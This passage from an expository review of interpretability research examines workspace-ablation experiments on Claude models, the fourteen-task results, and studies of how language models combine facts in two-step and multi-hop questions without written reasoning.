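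That is possible for the other half of the criterion, because a researcher can check beforehand whether the prompt specifies the operation. The question does specify the operation of detecting a French sentence in a Spanish passage, so the criterion seems to predict that the swap would change the answer. It didn't. Perhaps the model only has to detect a mismatch and doesn't need to identify the main language as Spanish. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and the same criterion could also have explained a changed answer.

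The paper lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the workspace. But when the researchers swapped one country for another in prompts about facts such as its capital or continent, the answer changed as intended in 42 of 48 trials. Both findings can be right, because a swap inserts competing content, which may override a mechanism that would have worked without the original content. A task can therefore count as automatic when the test is whether the model can do it with a concept removed, but not when the test is whether swapping the concept changes the answer.

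When the researchers made the same kind of swap with number words, the answer changed as intended in none of 48 trials, although those prompts also specified the operation. They suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the workspace, or may represent them in directions that the lens vectors don't match. The first explanation would count against the criterion and the second against the lens, but these trials can't distinguish between them.

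In a commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that the way the researchers found the lens vectors may explain some of the vectors' influence. The lens identifies directions that affect what the model will say, so it should tend to find directions with large effects inside the model. They still regard the range of effects as a significant finding that wasn't predictable from the method.

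An idea in Nanda's commentary could make the criterion less circular. It is efficient for the parts of a network to share one direction for a concept when many of them produce and use it, but they may not use the shared direction if only one part produces the concept and only one uses it. One could therefore count the parts of the network that use a piece of information and predict from that number whether it will appear in the workspace. This would also help explain why "Spanish" is readable even when the model is only continuing a passage, since many predictions depend on the language, whereas the character count is absent until someone asks for it.

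The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation than the small number of passages. Continuation, detection and line breaking are the only tasks in these two experiments that a swap did not disrupt, and three hand-picked examples are a weak basis for a general rule about automatic processing. If the answer changed for all eight passages in the language test, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 63% to 100%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a task where almost every answer changes from one where almost none do.

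A preliminary experiment comes closer to testing a prediction made in advance. People and other animals can learn without awareness that one signal predicts another if the two overlap in time, but according to Dehaene and colleagues, they need awareness if there is a gap of a second or two between the signals. Dehaene and colleagues proposed looking for something similar in Claude. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, suggested using sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Early results indicate that removing workspace content impairs the model's prediction of the last word when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

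This supports the comparison with the human workspace more than it supports the criterion. The operation is the same at every distance, so the criterion alone doesn't predict the difference. Longer distances may also make the task harder, and any disturbance may reduce performance more on harder tasks. Removing random directions of the same size would help separate these explanations, but the commentary doesn't report such a control.

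## Removing the workspace across fourteen tasks

A swap can test a task only if researchers know in advance which concept the task should depend on. To cover more kinds of work, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* removed the strongest workspace content from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token, whatever that content was, and measured how well the model still did on fourteen tasks. The researchers expected flexible reasoning to suffer and more automatic processing to survive.

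### How the ablation works

At each position, in every layer of a chosen band, the researchers found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the part of the residual stream that lay along each one. For a single lens vector v, scaled to length 1, the removal is

h_new = h − (h · v)v

where h · v measures how far the stream points along v. The ablation came in three strengths, light, medium and heavy, which differed only in how many layers the band covered.

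The researchers made one exception: they first ran the model normally and did not remove any token that was among its ten most likely next tokens at that position. Removing "Paris" just as the model was about to write "Paris" would make the answer worse whether or not the model had needed the workspace to work it out.

This protection is incomplete, because lens vectors overlap. Take a stream with two dimensions, in which the spared word has the vector (1, 0) and a word marked for removal has the vector (0.6, 0.8). If the stream is (2, 0), it contains only the spared word. But it also points 1.2 units along the other vector, so the removal gives

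(2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96)

The spared word has lost 36% of its strength although nobody targeted it. A likely answer with many active near-synonyms could lose more.

The researchers tested the ablation on 50 two-step questions, like the one about the animal that spins webs, to check that it removed the right kind of content. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy from almost perfect to almost zero. As a comparison for this test and for one on ordinary text, the researchers also removed random directions over the medium band.

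### Which tasks survived

The researchers compared the ablated model with two intact models, Sonnet 4.5 as the baseline and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose the right option in exams on academic and professional subjects | Near baseline, even when heavy |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Near baseline, even when heavy |
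| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | Near baseline, even when heavy |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Near baseline, even when heavy |
| Odd one out | Pick the item that doesn't belong | Near baseline, even when heavy |
| Two-step questions | Answer by way of an unstated fact | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
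| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text with every letter shifted along the alphabet | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarization | Summarize a text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K, answered directly | Solve a school math problem without showing any steps | Much less robust than with written steps |
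| GSM8K, with written steps | Solve the same problems step by step on the page | Much more robust |

The researchers conclude that without its workspace, the model can still parse a text, classify it and extract parts of it, but can no longer build an abstract picture of the context and write something that depends on that picture.

Difficulty does not determine which tasks bypass the workspace, despite the popular idea that the easy ones do. MMLU includes questions on law and medicine that most adults would get wrong, and the ablated model still answers them about as well as before. Yet it fails almost completely on two-step questions, even when they rely on facts a child could know, such as how many legs a spider has. Among simple word puzzles, it can still find the odd one out but can't reliably complete an analogy.

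The table also shows a pattern that the researchers don't discuss. In the five tasks that survived, the model selects something already in the prompt or gives one of a few fixed labels. In the seven where its score fell below Haiku 4.5's, it has to produce words that the prompt doesn't supply. SQuAD and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions, but only SQuAD includes a passage that contains the answer.

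This pattern may arise because the workspace holds intermediate results. A model that has to produce "8" from a description of a spider needs to store "spider" along the way, while a model that copies an answer from a passage can look back at the passage. But the pattern could also come from how the ablation affects different answer formats, and the fourteen scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

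### The same math problems, with and without written steps

Of the fourteen tasks, GSM8K comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the questions are identical and only the form of the answer changes. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are in three boxes of twelve plus five loose ones. A model that answers directly has to work out 36 internally and then add 5, while one that writes "3 × 12 = 36" can read the 36 from its own output.

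The researchers interpret the result to mean that writing out the steps puts on the page what the model would otherwise have to hold in its workspace. That is also why written reasoning matters for oversight, since people can read it.

The model needs the same facts and operations whether it writes out a solution or answers directly, so missing knowledge can't explain why the ablation harms direct answers more. Length can't explain it either, because written solutions are much longer and so give the ablation more opportunities to cause a mistake.

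However, the ablation spares likely next tokens, which affects the two versions differently. When the model is about to write "36", that number is almost certainly among its ten most likely tokens, so the ablation doesn't remove it. When the model answers directly, 36 is only a step on the way to 41 and may not be spared. The ablation might therefore harm the written version less partly because it removes less of what the model needs. The researchers could test this by sparing the intermediate numbers in the direct version too. If direct answers recovered, the model would have been relying on those numbers in its workspace.

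The direct answers may have failed for some reason other than the loss of the numbers. Swapping number words never changed the answer as intended, so small numbers may not pass through the workspace in a form the lens can capture. The ablation removes ten vectors at every position, so it could equally have removed information about what the problem required.

A second concern is that Sonnet 4.5 could probably only just solve some of the problems directly before the ablation, since language models usually solve more of them when they can write out the steps. A small disturbance could be enough to make it fail on those problems. Using only problems that the model reliably solves both with and without written steps would remove this initial difference.

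### Ordinary text

Another test ran the ablation on documents similar to pretraining text and measured how often the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same. At most positions, the ablation disturbed the prediction much less than it did on the two-step questions.

Removing the broadcast heads also changed few predictions, but it left most of the workspace readout in place. The ablation removes the strongest readouts directly, and most predictions are still unchanged.

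The two measurements aren't equally demanding, though. The researchers chose the two-step questions because each one requires an unstated fact, while the score for ordinary text averages over every position, including the many positions where grammar or spelling nearly determines the next token. The ablation also leaves out the ten most likely tokens, which favors a measure of whether the top token stays the same.

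The predictions that did change are more informative than the average. In the researchers' examples, the right word depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, or whether a passage about an imaging technique concerned diagnosis or physics.

Another example depended on the nationality of the botanist who named a species. To take an invented case, if a text describes a plant named by Linnaeus and continues "It was first described by the", a model that has inferred "Swedish" can predict that word next. Without the inference, it might predict "botanist" or a more common nationality, and the sentence would still read well. In the researchers' examples, the vectors that the ablation removed were often related to the missing inference, and the model likewise produced a fluent but generic continuation.

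This kind of error would be easy to miss in a test of fluency. The researchers selected the examples from positions where the ablation had an effect, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Removing ten vectors per position from the first third of the workspace layers also made Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness detached and mechanical, though they stayed fluent. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect. Claude's descriptions of another person's experience changed in the same way, so the effect isn't specific to what the model says about itself.

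### Why does trivia fail if recall is automatic?

The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the workspace, and Anthropic's summary for general readers also includes "recalling simple facts". But TriviaQA, which mostly tests factual recall, is among the tasks on which the model scored well below Haiku 4.5 once its workspace was removed.

The paper's description of the results contains the same tension. It says the surviving tasks involve "shallow classifications, comparisons, or factual recall", while the failing ones require "recall or free-form generation grounded in inferred content". Both descriptions include recall, so the difference would have to lie in the inferred content. The researchers don't examine TriviaQA separately, so the following explanations are untested.

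Some trivia questions may require two steps. To answer "Which river runs through the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics?", the model has to identify Paris before it can name the Seine. If TriviaQA contains many questions like this, the model's score on it could fall even though one-step recall is automatic. Separating the questions that name their subject from those that only describe it would show whether two-step questions cause the drop.

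The model might also retrieve the fact easily but lose it before answering. In Nanda's example from *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan". The ablation spares likely next tokens, so it spares "basketball" at "of" but can remove it at "Jordan". The model would then depend on the workspace to carry the fact between positions, even though looking it up took only one step. Sparing the correct answer at every position in the question would show whether this happens.

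A third possibility is that MMLU makes recall look more automatic than it is. Its questions list the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognize a fact, which people also find easier than producing one. If this explains the results, a model without the workspace would do well on TriviaQA if each question came with four options, and would do badly on MMLU if the options were removed.

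Song and colleagues found that removing deeper layers hurt MMLU performance much more when the model had to generate its answer, which gives some reason to take the third explanation seriously. Removing layers is a different intervention from removing workspace content, but the result shows that answer format can matter a lot on this same exam.

For now, the fourteen tasks give little support to the claim that models recall facts without the workspace. Of the tasks models could still do without it, only a multiple-choice exam relies heavily on stored knowledge, and models failed the most direct test of recall.

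### Could the answer format explain the results?

The researchers think the tasks divide as they do because some depend on the workspace more than others. Several features of the tests could produce a similar division, but the discussion of those features here goes beyond what the researchers report.

**Sparing likely tokens may protect short labels.** Just before the model answers an MMLU question, the letters A, B, C and D are probably all among its ten most likely tokens, so the ablation would spare every possible answer. The same applies to "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task. Once the model has begun to favor "B", that preference can pass through the remaining layers largely undisturbed.

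This can't be the whole explanation, because in the spider question the ablation also spares "8" but removes "spider". It can also remove the legal or medical concepts that a model might use to choose between A and B, yet MMLU scores hold up. The exception could still matter if the model chooses early. Turning it off in the early workspace layers, where the model is less likely to be preparing its next word, would test this.

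The exception helps less with long texts because it covers only words that are about to appear. In one of the paper's examples, Claude continued the line "The soldier marched into the night" with a second line ending in "fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of that second line, and replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". Ablation can therefore remove a planned rhyme well before it becomes a likely next token. Planned rhymes are a plausible reason, besides length, that sonnets depend on the workspace.

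**Guessing hides part of a loss.** Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right, then loses what it needs to answer a random fifth of them and guesses on those. Its score falls to 72% with open answers, where guesses almost never succeed, to 77% with four options, and to 82% with two. These scores are 80%, 86% and 91% of the original, although the underlying loss is the same.

A simple correction removes the difference:

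share retained = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

With two options, this gives (82 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 80%, which matches the result for open answers. The correction matters for small losses, but a model that could no longer do the task wouldn't score near the baseline by guessing. On MMLU, for example, guessing every answer would give a score of about 25%.

**Errors are more likely to accumulate in long answers.** If each token has a 99% chance of being acceptable, a one-token answer is fine 99% of the time, but a 140-token sonnet is error-free only about 24% of the time. Graders usually give partial credit, so the real penalty would be smaller. Nanda is also wary of intervening on models while they generate text, because changing whether a model outputs one particular word can affect what it writes afterward.

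Output length may contribute to the drops in sonnets, summaries and translations. It doesn't explain the results on the two-step questions, which have very short answers, or why GSM8K results are better with written steps. The researchers found that ablation in the early workspace layers only slightly lowered the quality of short stories, as rated by Claude Opus 4.6. But removing more vectors or using later layers tended to make responses less coherent, so ablation across a wider band of layers could harm long texts for reasons other than impaired reasoning.

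To separate the two effects, researchers could give the ablated model a correct translation up to a certain word, check only the next word it produces, and repeat this throughout the text. Earlier mistakes then couldn't affect later words. If accuracy still dropped mainly at words that depend on inferred content, the loss of the workspace would be the better explanation.

**Some tasks may be more fragile than others.** A random direction contains very little of a model's activity. Ten random directions in a stream of 1,600 dimensions, the width of the largest GPT-2 model, contain on average about 0.6% of the stream's squared length. The researchers select the ten lens vectors because they are strongly active, so removing them usually changes the stream much more. Unless the random removal is scaled up to match, it can't show whether a disturbance of that size in any direction would have caused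 the same damage.

The researchers used controls of matching size when they studied descriptions of experience, but the published comparison for the fourteen tasks shows the three ablation strengths and the intact Haiku 4.5. Comparing against Haiku 4.5 indicates how large a drop is, but not what caused it. Running the matched controls on every task would show whether translation and sonnets get worse under any strong disturbance or only when workspace content is lost.

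**A model may still solve a task after the ablation because part of the workspace remains.** Nanda expects lens vectors to capture only part of each concept, so removing them would leave the rest in place. In their commentary on the paper, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long write that a space built from single tokens may also omit concepts that belong in the workspace and include others that don't, which would distort any experiment on the workspace as a whole.

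MMLU could be especially vulnerable to this problem because technical terms often take several tokens. On a two-step question whose bridge was "photosynthesis", the J-lens showed only the fragment "phot". The researchers also built the template lens, which has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including multi-token ones. Swaps with the template lens worked about equally well for short and long words, while swaps with the J-lens became much less effective as words got longer. Repeating the MMLU test with template vectors would show whether expert knowledge bypasses the workspace or whether the first ablation left much of the workspace in place.

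The most useful experiment would change the answer format but not the facts. Researchers could offer 4, 6, 8 and 10 as options for the spider question, add options to TriviaQA, and remove them from MMLU, then apply both the workspace ablation and a random removal of the same size. If the workspace ablation still made the model fail the spider question with options, but not one-step questions in the same format, neither guessing nor short labels could explain the difference. If the model could still answer the spider question, much of the division between the fourteen tasks could come from the answer format.

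## Two-step factual questions: through the bridge or straight to the answer

A model can work out when the director of the 1991 film *Cape Fear* was born by first identifying the director as Martin Scorsese, who is the bridge, and then recalling that he was born in 1942. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could hardly answer two-step questions after researchers removed its strongest workspace content, so it probably uses bridges often. But the answer "1942" doesn't show that a model represented Scorsese.

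A model can learn a direct link if its training text combines the two facts. For example, if an article mentions *Cape Fear* and then gives its director's year of birth, a model can learn to predict "1942" from the title without using the director's name. A model can also sometimes guess correctly from a looser link, such as the film's release date. Most people who directed Hollywood films in 1991 were probably between 30 and 60, which narrows the year of birth to a few decades.

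The route matters if researchers later edit a fact stored in the model. Suppose they change which director it gives for the film. A model that goes through the bridge should then answer with the new director's year of birth, while a model with a direct link may still answer "1942".

### Knowing both facts and failing to combine them

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on 18 two-step tasks. Some required facts, such as the birth year of a film's director or the capital of the country a park is in. Others required translating a word's opposite into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt gave ten example inputs with their answers, followed by a new input.

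The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong, among those where it gets each step right separately. If a model gets both steps right for 60 questions and answers 36 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 24/60, or 40%. For Llama 3 3B, a small open model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. How often the model got both steps right on a task didn't predict the size of its gap.

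Larger models had smaller gaps, and so did models that could write out up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. These figures come from four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

| Model | Gap | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% | Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 74% | OLMo 2 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |

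Part of this gap comes from the prompts, which didn't name the relations. A model had to infer from the examples that it should answer a film title with a year of birth. With an added instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Some of the original failures therefore probably occurred because the models didn't recognize the task.

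### Two mechanisms behind correct answers

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the bridge at every layer of Llama 3 3B, to see how the model reached its correct answers. They kept only questions where the model knew both facts, from the 12 tasks where it had combined them correctly at least ten times. They scored each bridge as one divided by its rank in the lens, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1, and took the highest score across the layers.

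When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared before the Spanish answer, but the director's name almost never appeared when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. Most individual questions were clear-cut, since in 82% of them the bridge either reached the top two at some layer or never reached the top ten.

The number of steps didn't determine which route the model took. "Add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" have the same structure, but the intermediate number was easier to read in one than in the other. The direct route wasn't clearly worse either, since the strength of the bridge on a task was only weakly related to the model's accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

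However, failing to find the bridge in the lens is weak evidence that the model went straight to the answer. The researchers looked only for the first token of each name, which for the director of *Cape Fear* would be "Martin" or part of it. A model could represent Scorsese as a person without making "Martin" a likely next word.

A patching experiment provides some causal evidence. The researchers took activity from a run where the model was translating a word's opposite into German and copied it into a run where it was translating a different word's opposite into Spanish. Suppose the German run starts with "small" and the Spanish run with "hot". Without patching, the first should produce "groß" and the second "frío". If the copied activity contains "big", the Spanish run should shift toward "grande", which neither run would produce on its own.

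The predictions did shift this way in runs where the lens had shown a bridge, though the original answer lost much more than the new one gained. The effects were smaller on tasks about products and their manufacturers, but they were still larger in runs where the lens had shown a bridge. In arithmetic, the patch seemed mainly to carry over the other run's final answer. The lens therefore distinguishes two kinds of processing reasonably well for some tasks, but the causal evidence is much stronger for translated opposites than for sums.

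### What predicts the route

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model takes the direct route when the whole task amounts to a simple shift between the vectors it uses for input words and those it uses for output words. Let x be the input vector for a film title and y the output vector for the first token of the answer. They looked for one shift b that works for every pair in a task:

b = average of (y − x), predicted y = x + b

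This average is the least-squares solution for b. They fitted b on 100 examples and measured how closely x + b pointed in the direction of the correct y on the remaining examples. The better a task fitted a single shift, the weaker the bridge was in the lens, with r² = 0.65 across the 12 tasks. The average r² for several other Llama and OLMo models was about the same. A different method of reading the model's activity gave a much weaker relationship, at 0.30.

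A shift can fit well and still give the wrong answer. Take two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with answers (5, 1) and (5, −1). The best shift is (4.5, −0.5), which turns the first input into (5.5, −0.5). This prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct answer but 0.99 with the wrong one. The prediction for the second input is also closer to the wrong answer. The fit looks excellent because the two answers point in nearly the same direction.

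Years of birth could have this problem. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so every year in the 1940s starts with the token "194", and birth years spanning a century have only about ten different first tokens. The high score might therefore reflect how similar the answers are rather than the model's ability to shift a particular title to a particular year. This similarity could still encourage a direct route, because a model choosing among a few decades can often guess the first token without identifying the director. Comparing each score with that of a shift fitted to randomly shuffled answers would distinguish the two explanations.

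### Swapping the bridge in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether Claude's answers to 50 two-step factual questions changed when the bridge was changed. The researchers replaced each bridge with a random alternative from the same category, such as "spider" with "ant", and counted a success when the answer appropriate to the new bridge became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

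The vector for "spider" might partly encode "8", and swapping it would then change the answer without a second step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. The bridge swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the bridge before it has computed the answer.

Like Llama 3 3B, Claude also seems to use a bridge when it finds opposites in another language. When it was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long).

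Swaps failed for 15 of the 50 questions on each of the two larger models and for 23 on Haiku 4.5. In some cases, a direct link may have supplied the original answer. In others, the swap may have been too weak, or the model may not have known the relevant fact about the new bridge. In the researchers' separate test of sixteen one-step relations, doubling the strength of the swap raised successes from 76 to 101 out of 192, so weak swaps can explain some failures there. Haiku's lower score therefore doesn't show that it takes the direct route more often.

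The success rate also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure, an answer that changes to something wrong and an answer that stays the same. If the answer changed, the model must have been sensitive to the bridge, so only an unchanged answer can point to a direct link.

A second experiment tested whether the bridge has to be in the workspace. The researchers built a representation of each bridge without the Jacobian lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the bridge in different ways and subtracting the average for all bridges. For China, these prompts might mention the Great Wall or Beijing and ask about different things. They then split the representation into a workspace part, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. These are the results of swapping each part on 90 questions:

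| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the new bridge |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors, as before | 60% |
| The workspace part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the bridge's workspace content held fixed | 6% |

The remainder sometimes changed the answer, but mostly by changing the workspace first. Later layers seem to have copied the new bridge from the remainder into the workspace, and holding the workspace content fixed prevented this. When the model used the bridge to answer these questions, it nearly always did so through the workspace.

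However, the questions may not be typical. The researchers describe checking that a bridge was readable in the lens before swapping it. If they applied this check to the whole set, they would have excluded questions that the model answers by a direct link alone. On the remaining questions, a direct link may also have worked alongside the bridge, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas.

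### Does the bridge always come first?

If a model computes one step after another, the bridge should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trained model that works this way. By layer 5, the bridge was highly probable at the position of the first relation, and the second step followed. Khandelwal and Pavlick also cite a 2025 study by Yang, Li and colleagues on how models divide tasks into subtasks across layers. That study found signs of the compositional route in all its tasks.

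Longer questions complicate this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four hops in GPT-J, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity as it processed a question into a second prompt that made the model put that activity into words, and recorded the earliest layer at which each fact could be read. They call it layer-order inversion when a fact becomes readable at an earlier layer than a fact it depends on.

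On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable before the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable around layer 5 on average, at the subject of the question, and the answer around layer 10, at the last word. On four-hop questions in the same model, the final answer was readable at the last word around layer 4, before the first bridge appeared at the subject between layers 5 and 6. In GPT-J, by contrast, the final answer to four-hop questions appeared around layer 9, well after the first bridge.

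Liu and colleagues explain this as broad recall followed by selection. Suppose a question asks for the official language of the country where a certain author was born. The words "official language" can bring up "English" and "French" in the early layers before the model has identified the author, and deeper attention layers then select the answer that fits. In their causal tests, this early recall affected the final choice, and the effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer questions.

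An answer that is readable in an early layer could also be a lucky guess, because questions about languages and countries have only a few common answers. The earliest layer at which a word appears is sensitive to noise, so the researchers had to filter the output from the first layers.

Their counts of correct answers also give some reason to doubt a strict chain of steps. Among questions where Llama 3 8B knew every separate fact, it answered 609 of 1,029 two-hop questions correctly, or 59%. A four-hop question has three places where one fact must feed into the next. If each succeeded independently 59% of the time, the model would get 0.59³, or about 21%, of four-hop questions right. It actually got 275 of 672, or 41%.

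Guesses and direct links that skip several steps could produce this excess. Differences between questions could too, because a model that handles the first connection well may be dealing with a famous subject and so do well on the others. The calculation shows that a correct answer to a four-hop question is weak evidence that the model took four separate steps, but it doesn't prove that the model skips steps.

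### What a model has to see in training

Models often fail to combine facts because they store a fact in a form that lets them state it but not use it as an intermediate step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) looked at 1,302 books and other works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B could name. At the end of "was written by", the author was among the logit lens's top ten words for 78% of the works. In a sentence of the form "The person who wrote this work died in", the author was among the top ten for at most 0.1% of the works at the position where it would be the bridge, at every layer from 8 to 26.

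The logit lens may have missed some authors, but copying the author's representation from the first kind of sentence into the second at layer 8 increased accuracy from 27% to 39% on 758 questions. This suggests that the model had lacked a usable bridge in at least some cases. The repair had to be made separately for each fact; a general conversion from one form to the other, learned from half of the authors, didn't help with the other half.

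*Feature Resemblance* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this. The spider is the answer in "the web-spinning animal is a spider" and the subject in "a spider has eight legs". The paper proves that a simplified model can't combine two such facts unless its training data also includes examples that map the bridge (here, the spider) to itself, so that its representations as answer and as subject line up. The proof covers only the simplified setting, but the mismatch it describes resembles the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

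Invented facts can be used to test whether a model combines facts without relying on a direct link, because no earlier text can have contained the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn that a fictional person lives in Paris and then correctly answer which river runs through that person's city. Success on such a question is strong evidence for the compositional route, because the link between the person and the river is new.

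In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of their models' training text. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a university and other attributes, as well as a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also included two-step statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For the other group, it included only the separate facts.

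In one run, the model answered 97% of one-step questions about the second group correctly but only 1% of two-step questions. No training format raised two-step accuracy above 2%. Two-step accuracy reached 76% for people in the first group whom the researchers had left out of the later question-answering training. Text that left the friend out helped by itself, but text that always named the friend didn't. Three-step accuracy stayed at about 1% to 2% for everyone.

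The researchers conclude that the model learned associations about particular people from the extra text, not a general way of combining facts. This resembles the direct route more than the compositional one, because a model can learn to skip the bridge when a statement gives the friend's birthday without naming the friend. Someone who hadn't seen the training data could easily take high accuracy on two-step questions about the first group for reasoning.

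That makes shortcuts hard to rule out for models trained on ordinary text. A common approach is to discard questions that a model can answer from only part of the wording. Karmim and colleagues point out that this filtering doesn't control which facts appeared together in pretraining. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* includes a related check that replaces a question's subject with one that has a different bridge. The original model still gave the old answer on 7.9% of questions, where it was probably responding to the rest of the sentence. But the check can't detect a direct link from the subject to the answer, because changing the subject removes that link too.

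Supplying the facts in the prompt avoids the problem of how the model stored them, but even the largest models in *Physics of Language Models* didn't reliably beat guessing on such questions. The paper recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, while the model is still acquiring knowledge.

### How many hops current models manage

Frontier models do far better than these results suggest, even without writing out their reasoning. To measure this, researchers have to stop the model from reasoning in text before it answers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, using special prompts and restrictions on the output format.

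In September 2026, Subramani gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 handwritten questions, telling the models to answer with their very first token. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 responses from each model. One set of questions all ended in the same way. The model had to find the inventor after whom a capital's airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differed in how directly they identified the capital:

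| How the question identified the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Training text is unlikely to link Einstein's birthplace to an element by this path, so the model probably has no direct link from start to finish. Accuracy also falls as the chain gets longer, which is expected if the model has to work through the steps. But some steps lower accuracy more than others. Replacing the Danube with the river through Ulm lowered it only from 70% to 62%, which could be chance with 50 samples of each question. Text often mentions Ulm and the Danube together, so the model may need hardly any extra work for that step.

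Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The test is informal, and according to the post, the hop counts in its graphs may be off by one. Repeating a question 20 or 50 times shows how reliably a model answers it, but 24 questions are too few to establish a precise limit. Still, a model that gets 100% on the Belgrade question is doing something that none of the small models trained from scratch could do.

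The difference is consistent with the finding that models need exposure to combined facts. The people in the second group of Karmim's experiment never appeared in any two-step statement, while Belgrade and the Danube appear in many. A large model may have learned from other combinations to use famous names as bridges, and can then use them in a new one.

Subramani suspects that Astra also benefits from looping, in which a model sends its activity through the same layers more than once. In an ordinary model, the bridge may form only after the layers that store the next fact. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which copying activity from later layers back into earlier ones improved answers, and looping would similarly let the model go through the earlier layers again after the bridge has formed. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model and not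 to recurrence. Raschka, who wrote about looped models after Astra's release, treats the accounts of its architecture as rumors.

### Which questions are likely to take which route

A famous subject makes both routes easier, so fame alone doesn't determine which one a model takes. A model trained on a lot of text about Scorsese can readily represent him as a bridge, but it has also had more opportunities to link his films directly to facts about him. The route probably depends more on how often the subject and the answer appear together without the bridge, and on how few answers are plausible.

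By this reasoning, a model is likely to answer directly when asked for the birth year of a well-known film's director, or for the capital of the country where a famous landmark is located. It is more likely to use the bridge when the combination is unusual but the bridge is familiar, as in a question about an invented person who lives in Paris. Many questions fall in between, like the one about Dallas, and both routes can contribute to the same answer. When the facts are obscure and the model learned them separately, it may have neither route and fail to answer correctly.

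For *Cape Fear*, this predicts that swapping Scorsese for another director may not change a model's answer when it is asked for the director's year of birth. The same swap should change the answer when the model is asked how many letters are in the director's surname, because hardly any text connects the film to the number eight.

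## Arithmetic and long chains: answers reached without all the steps

In arithmetic, researchers know every intermediate result in advance, so they can check whether a model forms each one. They can't do this as easily with factual questions, because a model may have learned a link that nobody thought to look for.

### Three results in order

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" with 49. A person would get 21 from the parentheses, double it to 42 and add 7. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the J-lens to track 21, 42 and 49 at the last position of the prompt. None was readable in the first third of the model. All three then rose together in the lens's rankings until around layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final few layers.

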